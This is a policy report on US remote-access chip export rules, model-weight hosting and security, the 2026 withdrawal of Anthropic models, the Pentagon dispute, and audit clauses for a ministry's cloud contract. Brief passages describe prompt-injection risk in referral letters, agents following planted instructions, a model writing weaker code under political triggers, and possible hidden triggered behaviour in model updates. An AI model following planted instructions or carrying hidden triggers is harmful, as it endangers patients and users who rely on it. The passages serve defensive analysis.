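The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds a general rule on remote use to the export regulations at 15 CFR 744.24. Its text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term. The rule partly keeps the 2009 advice, because renting out computing is still not an export. Instead, it requires a licence to supply or transfer a chip for a data centre that will rent certain customers more computing than the rule allows.

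A company deciding whether it needs a licence has to work through these questions:

1. **Chips.** Does the transaction involve advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology? Building the chips into a foreign-made server makes no difference, however small their share of its value.
2. **Customers.** Will the data centre supply computing, directly or indirectly, to a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does? The data centre's own location is irrelevant.
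3. **Quantity.** Will those customers have access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power?
4. **Knowledge.** Does the company making the shipment or transfer know this?
5. **Exemption.** Is the computing for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop?

If the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no, the company must apply for a licence, which the bureau considers case by case.

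Under the knowledge test in the export regulations, a person "knows" something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the person deliberately avoids finding out. A dealer who sells 4,000 chips to a new company with no website, no other customers and a Chinese guarantor therefore takes a legal risk by not asking who will use them. But if the dealer asks sensible questions and is told convincing lies, the dealer may well have no knowledge in the legal sense.

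The rule also covers later changes. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve Norwegian banks and two years later rents most of them to a company in Shanghai. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this change needs a licence even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Without this provision, an operator could name an acceptable customer when buying the chips and replace it afterwards.

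Data centres that were already above the threshold on the date of publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year, but less so for one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out. Other sanctions may still apply to the latter.

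The recommender exemption lets retailers and social media companies keep using chips abroad for a purpose that the bureau does not consider a comparable threat. It is also the hardest part to verify. A retailer with 5,000 H100s in Singapore could use them for product suggestions during the day and train a language model on them at night. The data centre's invoices would look the same in both cases, so an operator that does not monitor the workload can only rely on what the customer tells it.

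The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to count the computing it rents to Chinese customers.

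Host governments have a reason to cooperate too. The bureau has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It can also add countries to the five.

### The threshold in chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) to compare chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score for both. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

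Nvidia's specifications for the standard server version of the H100 list a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP does not count this. The H100's TPP score is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824. This is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listing the H200, which has the same peak speed but more memory, among chips that score below 21,000.

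Each H100 counts for 15,824 towards the threshold of 12,000,000, so a data centre could give Chinese customers access to up to 758 H100s without crossing it. The number is smaller for newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | Year announced | Approximate TPP | Chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 333 |

The threshold limits computing speed, so a customer that rents 758 H100s for an afternoon counts the same as one that keeps them for three years. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. On 758 chips, the same job would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, while a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at 40% of peak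 speed. The threshold therefore obstructs the largest training runs, but a company willing to wait could still train a model as good as V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024.

12,000,000 TPP is a small share of a large data centre's capacity. If Microsoft uses "equivalent" to mean equal TPP, its UAE licences up to late 2025 covered about 409 million TPP (81,900 × 4,992). Renting 3% of that to Chinese companies would cross the threshold.

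### Splitting orders and owners

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to rent 3,000 H100s abroad, about four times what the threshold allows. It could rent 750 in each of four data centres, with a score of 11,868,000 at each. But the rule adds together the scores of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the four sites are linked, their combined score is about 47 million.

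This works better against training than against inference. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so the four sites would need fast connections and common software, which an investigator could find. Chips that answer users' questions do not need to communicate with chips at other sites. The company could put a copy of its model at each site, send a quarter of its users to each, and might then argue that the sites were not linked.

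The company could instead rent all 3,000 chips in one building under ten names, with 300 chips and a score of 4.7 million for each. If the operator learns that any three of the ten belong to the same Chinese parent, their combined score exceeds the threshold. The rule's summary refers to compute supplied to "companies", while its background section refers to access for "an entity", so a cautious operator would add up the compute of all its D:5 customers, whether or not they are related. But if all ten customers appear to belong to unrelated people in Singapore, the operator would not add their compute together.

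A customer can also reach the threshold by adding chips over time. If it starts with 500 H100s and asks for 300 more six months later, the operator needs a licence before it connects the 259th new chip. A billing system could easily be set to block the order at that point, provided somebody has recorded the customer's nationality correctly.

Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing for D:5 customers separate. This would help honest operators count that computing, but it would also show dishonest ones how to stay under the limit at each site. The bureau could reduce the problem by counting all the computing that one corporate group rents anywhere, but each operator sees only its own share, so only the customer knows the total.

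### Customer screening

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to screen customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk ones. They argued that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can limit or end a single customer's use.

The Biden administration ordered something similar that month. In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large, potentially dangerous model. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying AI order a year later.

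Export controls brought back customer screening. In January 2026, the United States began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions described in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must describe the buyer's procedures for preventing remote use by prohibited parties, such as military organisations, and list the intended remote customers in certain countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba. The November rule extends the duty much further, requiring data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

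In practice, an operator has to ask about five things, and a determined customer can conceal each of them.

| What the operator asks | Usual evidence | How a customer can conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company registration, directors' passports | A new company with local directors |
| Who owns it? | Share registers, signed declarations | Shareholders who hold the shares for someone else |
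| Who controls it? | Loan agreements, board rules, major contracts | A private side agreement |
| Who will use the computing? | User lists, login addresses, resale contracts | Undisclosed resale, or logins relayed through another country |
| What is it for? | A description of the work | A false description |

Ownership is the weak point because the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. This test predates the November rule. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies already faced limits on buying advanced chips, and that lawyers regarded the June 2026 US guidance on them as mainly a clarification. A subsidiary that carries its parent's name is easy to identify, but a Singapore company owned by a British Virgin Islands fund is much harder to identify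 if the fund's only investor is in Shenzhen and the public registers don't show this.

A Chinese company might control a data centre's customer in Singapore without owning any shares in it, by lending it the money to rent the chips, buying everything it produces and choosing its chief engineer. The due diligence duty covers control as well as ownership, so an operator that discovers the loan should investigate. But the customer's ultimate parent would still, on paper, be in Singapore, so the operator and the bureau could disagree about whether a licence was needed.

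The operator also has a financial reason not to investigate its customers closely. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a customer with 2,000 H100s pays $35 million a year. The knowledge test is meant to counter this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but officials must first notice the case and then prove what the operator avoided finding out.

Officials or journalists can find useful evidence outside the company by comparing a customer's stated business with its size, tracing who pays the invoices and searching company registers in several countries. Reuters read more than 50 public tender documents and reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations were seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. It also reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and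 H100 chips, which the university could not freely buy. A Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, supplied the account.

US rules did not forbid the university from renting the chips, but the case is still a useful test of screening. The university disclosed the purchase openly in China but used an intermediary, Yunda, to get access to Amazon's services. A check on the account holder alone could have identified only Yunda. The journalists found the university because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders, which a private company would not have had to do.

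The November rule would probably not have changed the outcome. At an assumed $12 per chip per hour, $28,000 pays for eight H100s for 12 days. Their combined score is about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold. By design, the rule concentrates on large users, which keeps the number of customers to investigate manageable and leaves small users alone.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate complaint is that the rule disrupts existing orders and projects. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.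 A defender of the rule could answer that it bans none of these projects outright and that licences will let the legitimate ones proceed. Whether they can proceed depends on how quickly the bureau decides, because a data centre with a loan to repay may not survive a long wait.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government has published no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries. It also asks whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have achieved as much. SemiAnalysis supplies some of the missing evidence, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. It also notes that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Part of the difference is innocent, because China records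 where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first sent, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers.

These figures support the licence requirement for Indonesia and Malaysia better than they support the rule on remote access, since smuggling chips is a different problem from renting access to them. They also don't explain the choice of Brazil. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States.

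Operators have a fair grievance about past deployments, because many rented computing to Chinese customers relying on the government's advice of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments. If the bureau punished companies for following its published advice, others would have less reason to rely on it in future. The 90-day period eases the change for operators that apply in time.

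Johnson reports that the government issued the rule without prior notice or a chance to comment, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 while the rule is already in force. Advance notice would have let companies point out problems with the threshold before it applied to them. It would also have given anyone planning to evade the rule some months to ship chips and sign contracts, which is a good reason to act quickly in this case.

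Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued to President Trump for looser controls, saying that American companies competing abroad would help push back Chinese rivals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, disagrees. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls the rule an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese companies could replace the rented computing with chips made in China. If they could, American companies would lose sales and the rule would achieve little. CSIS judged in early 2025 that China could not match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at scale, which favours the rule for now. But the controls also give Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers, so the American advantage may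 shrink over time.

A dispute within the government may weaken enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". If McGuire is right, the office that must now check customer lists and inspect foreign data centres did not want that responsibility. Bureaucracy Times says the government has not explained how it will measure success. The government could publish how many data centres its officials visited and how often they found the chips and customers the operator had reported.

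SemiAnalysis notes that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule does not cover these data centres because their chips are never exported. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access directly.

### What the ministry should ask its provider

If the ministry is in Malaysia and its provider is a Singaporean company, the provider would need a US licence for each new shipment of advanced chips. The licence's terms might affect the ministry's patients even though the ministry never sees those terms.

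A licence could allow American officials to inspect the site. They would be there to count chips and examine customer records, but an inspector with broad rights might ask to see a running system. The ministry's access clause should require the provider to keep inspectors away from ministry data, and to tell the ministry before accepting any licence term that conflicts with this. A foreign government could also learn how much computing the ministry uses from the provider's customer reports, so the contract should limit them to what the licence requires.

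The provider's other customers are a further risk. If one of them turned out to have a hidden Chinese parent, the US government might stop the provider's chip supply, leaving the ministry with ageing machines and no replacements. The ministry could ask bidders how much of their capacity serves D:5 customers, how they check ownership, and whether any US authority is investigating them. It should also require notice within 24 hours if a licence is suspended or refused.

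The ministry might need its own licence. Its standby service would use up to 32 chips, far below the remote access threshold, but the licence requirement for the five countries depends on the destination, and the ministry is not an American company. It should apply well before it needs the machines, or buy from a supplier that already has them in the country and can show a licence permitting the transfer.

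## Setting conditions on hosted models

A government that licenses chips can count them, and each chip is in only one place at a time. A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Whoever has the copy can run it for as long as they have suitable hardware, and the developer cannot recall it. If a hospital instead uses the model through a hosted service, it sends prompts and receives answers without ever holding the weights, and the company running the service can cut off its access within minutes.

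Developers want readable weights in as few places as possible, while customers want assurance that the model will remain available. The hosting arrangement determines who can read the weights and who can withdraw the model.

| Power | Developer runs the service | Cloud provider runs a copy | Customer runs published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompts | Developer and its host | Provider; developer if the contract allows it | Customer |
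| Replace the model | Developer | Provider, with a version from the developer | Customer |
| Stop the service | Developer or its host | Provider; developer through its contract | Customer |
| Limit what the model may be used for | Developer | Developer and provider | Developer, by a licence that is hard to enforce |
| Decide how the model behaves | Developer | Developer; provider through its filters | Developer, until the customer retrains it |

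### Four conditions

**Where the weights may be stored.** A clause that keeps "the weights" in one country may cover many copies. A 400-gigabyte model fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, so a data centre with 500 such servers may hold 500 complete copies, plus those on its disks. The clause should also list the sites used for backups and spare capacity.

Model weights, like prompts, are readable on an ordinary server while the model runs, so an administrator of that server could copy them. The developer therefore needs limits on privileged access for much the same reason as the ministry, and depends on the host to follow those limits.

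The host can control which customers may call the model by refusing an account or closing it later. However, a customer who has collected millions of answers can still train another model to imitate them after the account is closed.

The developer supplies a new version of the model, the host installs it, and the customer may find out only when the answers change. A customer that has tested one version on its own work should have the right to refuse another.

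### RAND's security levels

How well a host should guard the weights depends on who might want them. In a report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) define five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, one co-author's company, counts 38 distinct attack methods in it. The table gives examples of the measures a host would need at each level.

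| Level | Attacker | Examples of what a host would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords, current software, locked doors |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Encrypted storage, a second login factor, monitoring |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few copies, few authorised people, nobody able to export weights alone |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Weights that administrators cannot read even while the model runs |
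| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, and physical limits on how much data can leave |

A host with a high security level can still fail to protect the model if the developer is careless with its own copies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and expected developers to confine weights to data centres over time. Nevo and colleagues recommend moving all copies to a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them.

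Limits on outgoing data are among the more practical measures against a very capable thief. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid notice would need about a year to copy a 400-gigabyte model. The developer may have replaced the model by then.

The top level is also the hardest to verify. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. A host can pay testers to imitate a criminal gang, but few testers could imitate an attacker who uses unpublished methods. A host claiming to meet level 5 would therefore have to rely largely on arguments about the system's design.

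Even perfect security for a model's weights would protect only part of what its developer knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee could pass some of them on in a short conversation.

The theft of a commercial model would do the ministry little direct harm, but the theft of its own fine-tuned weights could expose traces of patients' records. The most likely thief is someone with a login, so the ministry could reasonably ask for level 3 and the name of an outside firm that has tested it.

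### The export control on weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States seemed about to require licenses to store model weights abroad. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled goods and technology. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them.

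The bureau chose to control weights because they are the expensive part of a model. Competitors can often look up or work out a model's architecture, but training new weights takes a large cluster of chips. The bureau also accepted that American developers would need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore required a licence for exports to any destination, with some exceptions. Officials were to consider the country, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to, so the licence would in effect have been a hosting condition.

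Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments about the whole rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster report that the bureau formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also restricted remote access to chips.

An American developer that wants to put its best model in a foreign data centre may still need a licence for the chips, but the model's weights no longer have their own entry on the export control list. One argument for leaving them out is that files can cross borders without a customs check and developers already have a commercial reason to prevent theft. But developers may spend less on security than the public would want, because they would bear only their own losses from a theft. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example,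 most of the harm would fall on others.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for advanced AI models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

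*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A host can enforce a condition on who may call a model only as precisely as its customer records allow. Better records might have preserved access for Americans, but they would not have helped the ministry, whose doctors are nearly all foreign persons under US law.

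It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Anthropic's customers received answers, never the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the directive stretched the regulations, because a user has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access is not a release. The bureau's older advice on cloud computing supports this reading. The listing for model weights, 4E091, was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, because the administration had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule by May 2025 but had not rescinded it. The essay mistakenly says the rule was rescinded that month, and concludes on that basis that Commerce could not have relied on the listing.

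Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It says Amazon apparently triggered the decision by reporting a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and objects that the government had set no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. A defender could reply that Mythos had shown unusual hacking abilities and that Congress might have taken years to write a threshold. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

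The models returned on 1 July. Conner's article lists no terms that Anthropic had to meet first. Without knowing any such terms, a customer cannot judge whether the same thing is likely to happen again.

Conner bases the charge of licensing on what happened next. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly described the supposedly voluntary testing programme as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

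The administration reportedly finished the framework for this programme in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the document and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter to a foreign health ministry, depending on what counts as sharing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing to obtain information about the framework. Some secrecy may be justified if the framework describes how to test for hacking abilities, but it is harder to justify withholding the list of companies and models covered.

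If the ministry had been using Fable 5, it would have lost access to the model for 19 days, even if all the records and servers had been in its own capital. If the service cost €10 million a year, the ministry would have paid about €520,000 for that period unless the contract suspended the fees. The directive named only two models, so the ministry could have switched to an older one if it had already tested it.

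### A Chinese model on domestic servers

Published weights avoid this problem because no government can withdraw a file the ministry has already downloaded. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The ministry might reject a Chinese company's online service because prompts would go to China, and instead run the same company's published model in its own building.

This stops prompts from reaching the developer. The weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software that runs them can, so the ministry should block outgoing connections from the servers and inspect any program code that comes with the model. Files in some older formats can also run hidden commands when a server opens them, and the ministry can avoid those formats. It can check all of this without trusting the developer.

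The model will still behave as its developer trained it to, whichever country hosts it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an accidental effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage.

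Another weakness, a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, is more likely to affect a hospital. A referral letter could carry such an instruction in a hidden line of text. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested software agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on leading American models. The centre has an interest in promoting American models, and newer Chinese models may do better, so the ministry should run this test itself on the model it intends to use.

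The ministry could also retrain the model to remove unwanted behaviour, but this can remove useful safeguards too. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that fine-tuning defeats controls built into a model, while controls outside it can survive. Filters on the ministry's own servers would therefore be more dependable than safeguards inside the weights.

A ban on Chinese models would be simpler, but it would substitute the developer's nationality for testing. A ban makes most sense where a hidden fault could do great damage and testers are unlikely to find it, as in software that controls a power station. For drafting letters that a doctor reads before signing, a tested Chinese model with no outside connection may be less risky than a hosted American one that can suddenly become unavailable. The case for excluding the Chinese model would be much stronger if it recommended treatments without a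 doctor's review.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department has argued that an American developer can be a danger too. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

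Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits.

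Anthropic replied that it could not interfere once the Pentagon had deployed a model, because it could not see prompts, change the model or shut it down. A model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. The limits on use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software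 could try the same thing, and that only Anthropic's public disagreement with the Pentagon set it apart from them.

Lin held that the law applies to covert sabotage by an adversary, not to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not shown that it considered milder measures. An email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, also counted against the government. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

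A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by a 2–1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology.

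The two judges in the majority had signalled this view at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

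On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government was right that a developer keeps some influence over a model it cannot access, because the developer decides what goes into the next version. No test can rule out a hidden response to a phrase that the testers never try. But this risk applies to every developer, including those on friendly terms with the Pentagon, so it is a better argument for strict conditions on updates than for excluding one company. The real-time telephone call is a more specific concern. A contract that requires the customer to ask permission during an emergency gives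 the developer a veto if the customer honours it, whether or not the developer can turn the model off.

### The ministry's model clause

The ministry needs protection against both a developer's influence and a sudden withdrawal. The following terms would sit beside its location and access clauses.

1. **Named model.** The provider shall answer the ministry's requests only with the model version in Schedule D, together with the filters and standing instructions listed there.
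2. **Updates.** The provider shall give 60 days' notice of a new version and a test copy. It shall not switch versions without the ministry's written approval, and shall keep the old version available for 12 months after the notice.
3. **Powers of the developer.** Schedule E lists every way in which the model's developer can read prompts, change the model or stop it. The developer shall have no other such power.
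4. **Limits on use.** All limits on how the ministry may use the model appear in the contract. Nobody may require the ministry to seek permission for an individual use.
5. **Fine-tuned weights.** The provider shall keep these encrypted when not in use, shall use them for no other customer and shall delete them when the contract ends. It shall return the ministry's training examples in a format that other systems can read.
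6. **Withdrawal.** If an authority or the developer orders the model's withdrawal, the provider shall tell the ministry within one hour, unless the law forbids it, and switch to the replacement in Schedule F. Fees for the withdrawn model stop at once.

Developers may resist the term on updates, because running an old version for one customer ties up chips. The ministry could offer to pay for those chips. It should also expect some pressure to update, since an old model keeps its faults and someone may discover a new way to trick it. Fixing the filters might be enough in the meantime, and the ministry can test that fix more quickly than a new model.

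The withdrawal term cannot override an export order. The replacement should therefore come from a different developer, preferably one in another country, or be an open-weight model on the ministry's standby machines. Doctors should use the replacement for a day every few months, so that the ministry learns its weaknesses before it has to depend on it.

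## Writing and using audit rights

The ministry's clauses on location, access and the model rely heavily on the provider's own records, so the ministry also needs a right to check those records against the machines and the people who run them.

If the ministry is in the EU, it already has a basic audit right. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits and inspections by that customer or its auditor. The contract has to specify how much notice the customer must give, who pays, and what happens after a bad result, because the article does not cover these points.

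### The terms and how they fail

The table lists ten points for the contract. The middle column gives typical ways a provider's standard terms can leave the customer with a right it cannot use.

| Term | How a standard contract can hollow it out | Wording that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Only an auditor the provider approves | The customer, its regulator and any auditor either appoints |
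| Records | "Relevant documentation", which the provider selects | A list that includes access logs, network records and staff lists |
| Systems | Only the customer's own account | Every system that can reach the customer's data, including management software |
| Sites | "Data centres", which leaves out administrators' offices | Every address that holds data or from which anyone has access |
| Notice | 60 days, at a time both sides agree | Ten working days, and none for a few visits a year |
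| Frequency | Once a year, whatever happens | Once a year, plus a visit after any breach or reasonable suspicion |
| Subcontractors | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain their cooperation | The same rights in every subcontract |
| Copies | Viewing on a screen in the provider's office | Copies to take away, without other customers' data |
| Cost | The provider's staff time at its usual rates | Each side pays its own costs, unless the audit finds a serious breach |
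| Repair | The provider will "consider" the findings | A deadline for each class of fault, and a second check |

A provider can also override the whole list with one sentence elsewhere in its terms, in which the customer agrees to exercise its audit right by accepting the provider's latest assurance report. The ministry's staff could then not enter a building or open a log. The audit clause should therefore prevail over the provider's other terms, as the location clause does.

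Fees can discourage audits just as effectively. If the provider assigns four people to a visit of five eight-hour days and bills €300 an hour for each, the ministry owes €48,000 on top of what it pays its own auditors.

Long notice gives the provider time to tidy up before an audit. The accounting firm EY reports that in several early inspections under EU rules, financial firms had adjusted their documents shortly beforehand. Updating a policy before a visit is not necessarily dishonest, but an auditor who reads only the new version learns little about how people worked before the update. The ministry can reduce the problem by requiring the provider to preserve all logs and documents, including earlier versions, from the moment it receives notice.

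### DORA's terms for financial firms

The most complete legal model is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms must put in their contracts with technology suppliers. It does not bind a health ministry, but the ministry can copy its terms.

The strictest terms apply to technology that supports a "critical or important" function, such as a bank's payments. The contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. No other contract or internal policy may limit the effective use of these rights, which should rule out a term that replaces every visit with a report. The supplier must cooperate fully. If an inspection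 would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier may agree on another form of assurance.

The financial firm has duties too. It must decide in advance which areas it will audit and how often. When the technology is complex, it must also check that its auditors have the necessary skills. Few internal audit departments could understand a cloud provider's management software, so many firms will need outside specialists.

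Under DORA, a very small financial firm may agree to delegate its audit rights to an independent third party whom the supplier appoints. The ministry should not copy this concession, because it lets the supplier choose its own inspector.

A provider that agrees to the word "unrestricted" may also be promising more than it can lawfully deliver. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, argued that the phrase seems to contradict a national law on communications services. If the contract names the few things an auditor may not see, such as other customers' messages, the provider has less room to argue during a visit.

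The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) allows firms to use their own or appointed auditors, join other customers in a pooled audit, or use certificates and reports that the supplier makes available. The Commission explained that the first option is the rule and the others are for use where appropriate.

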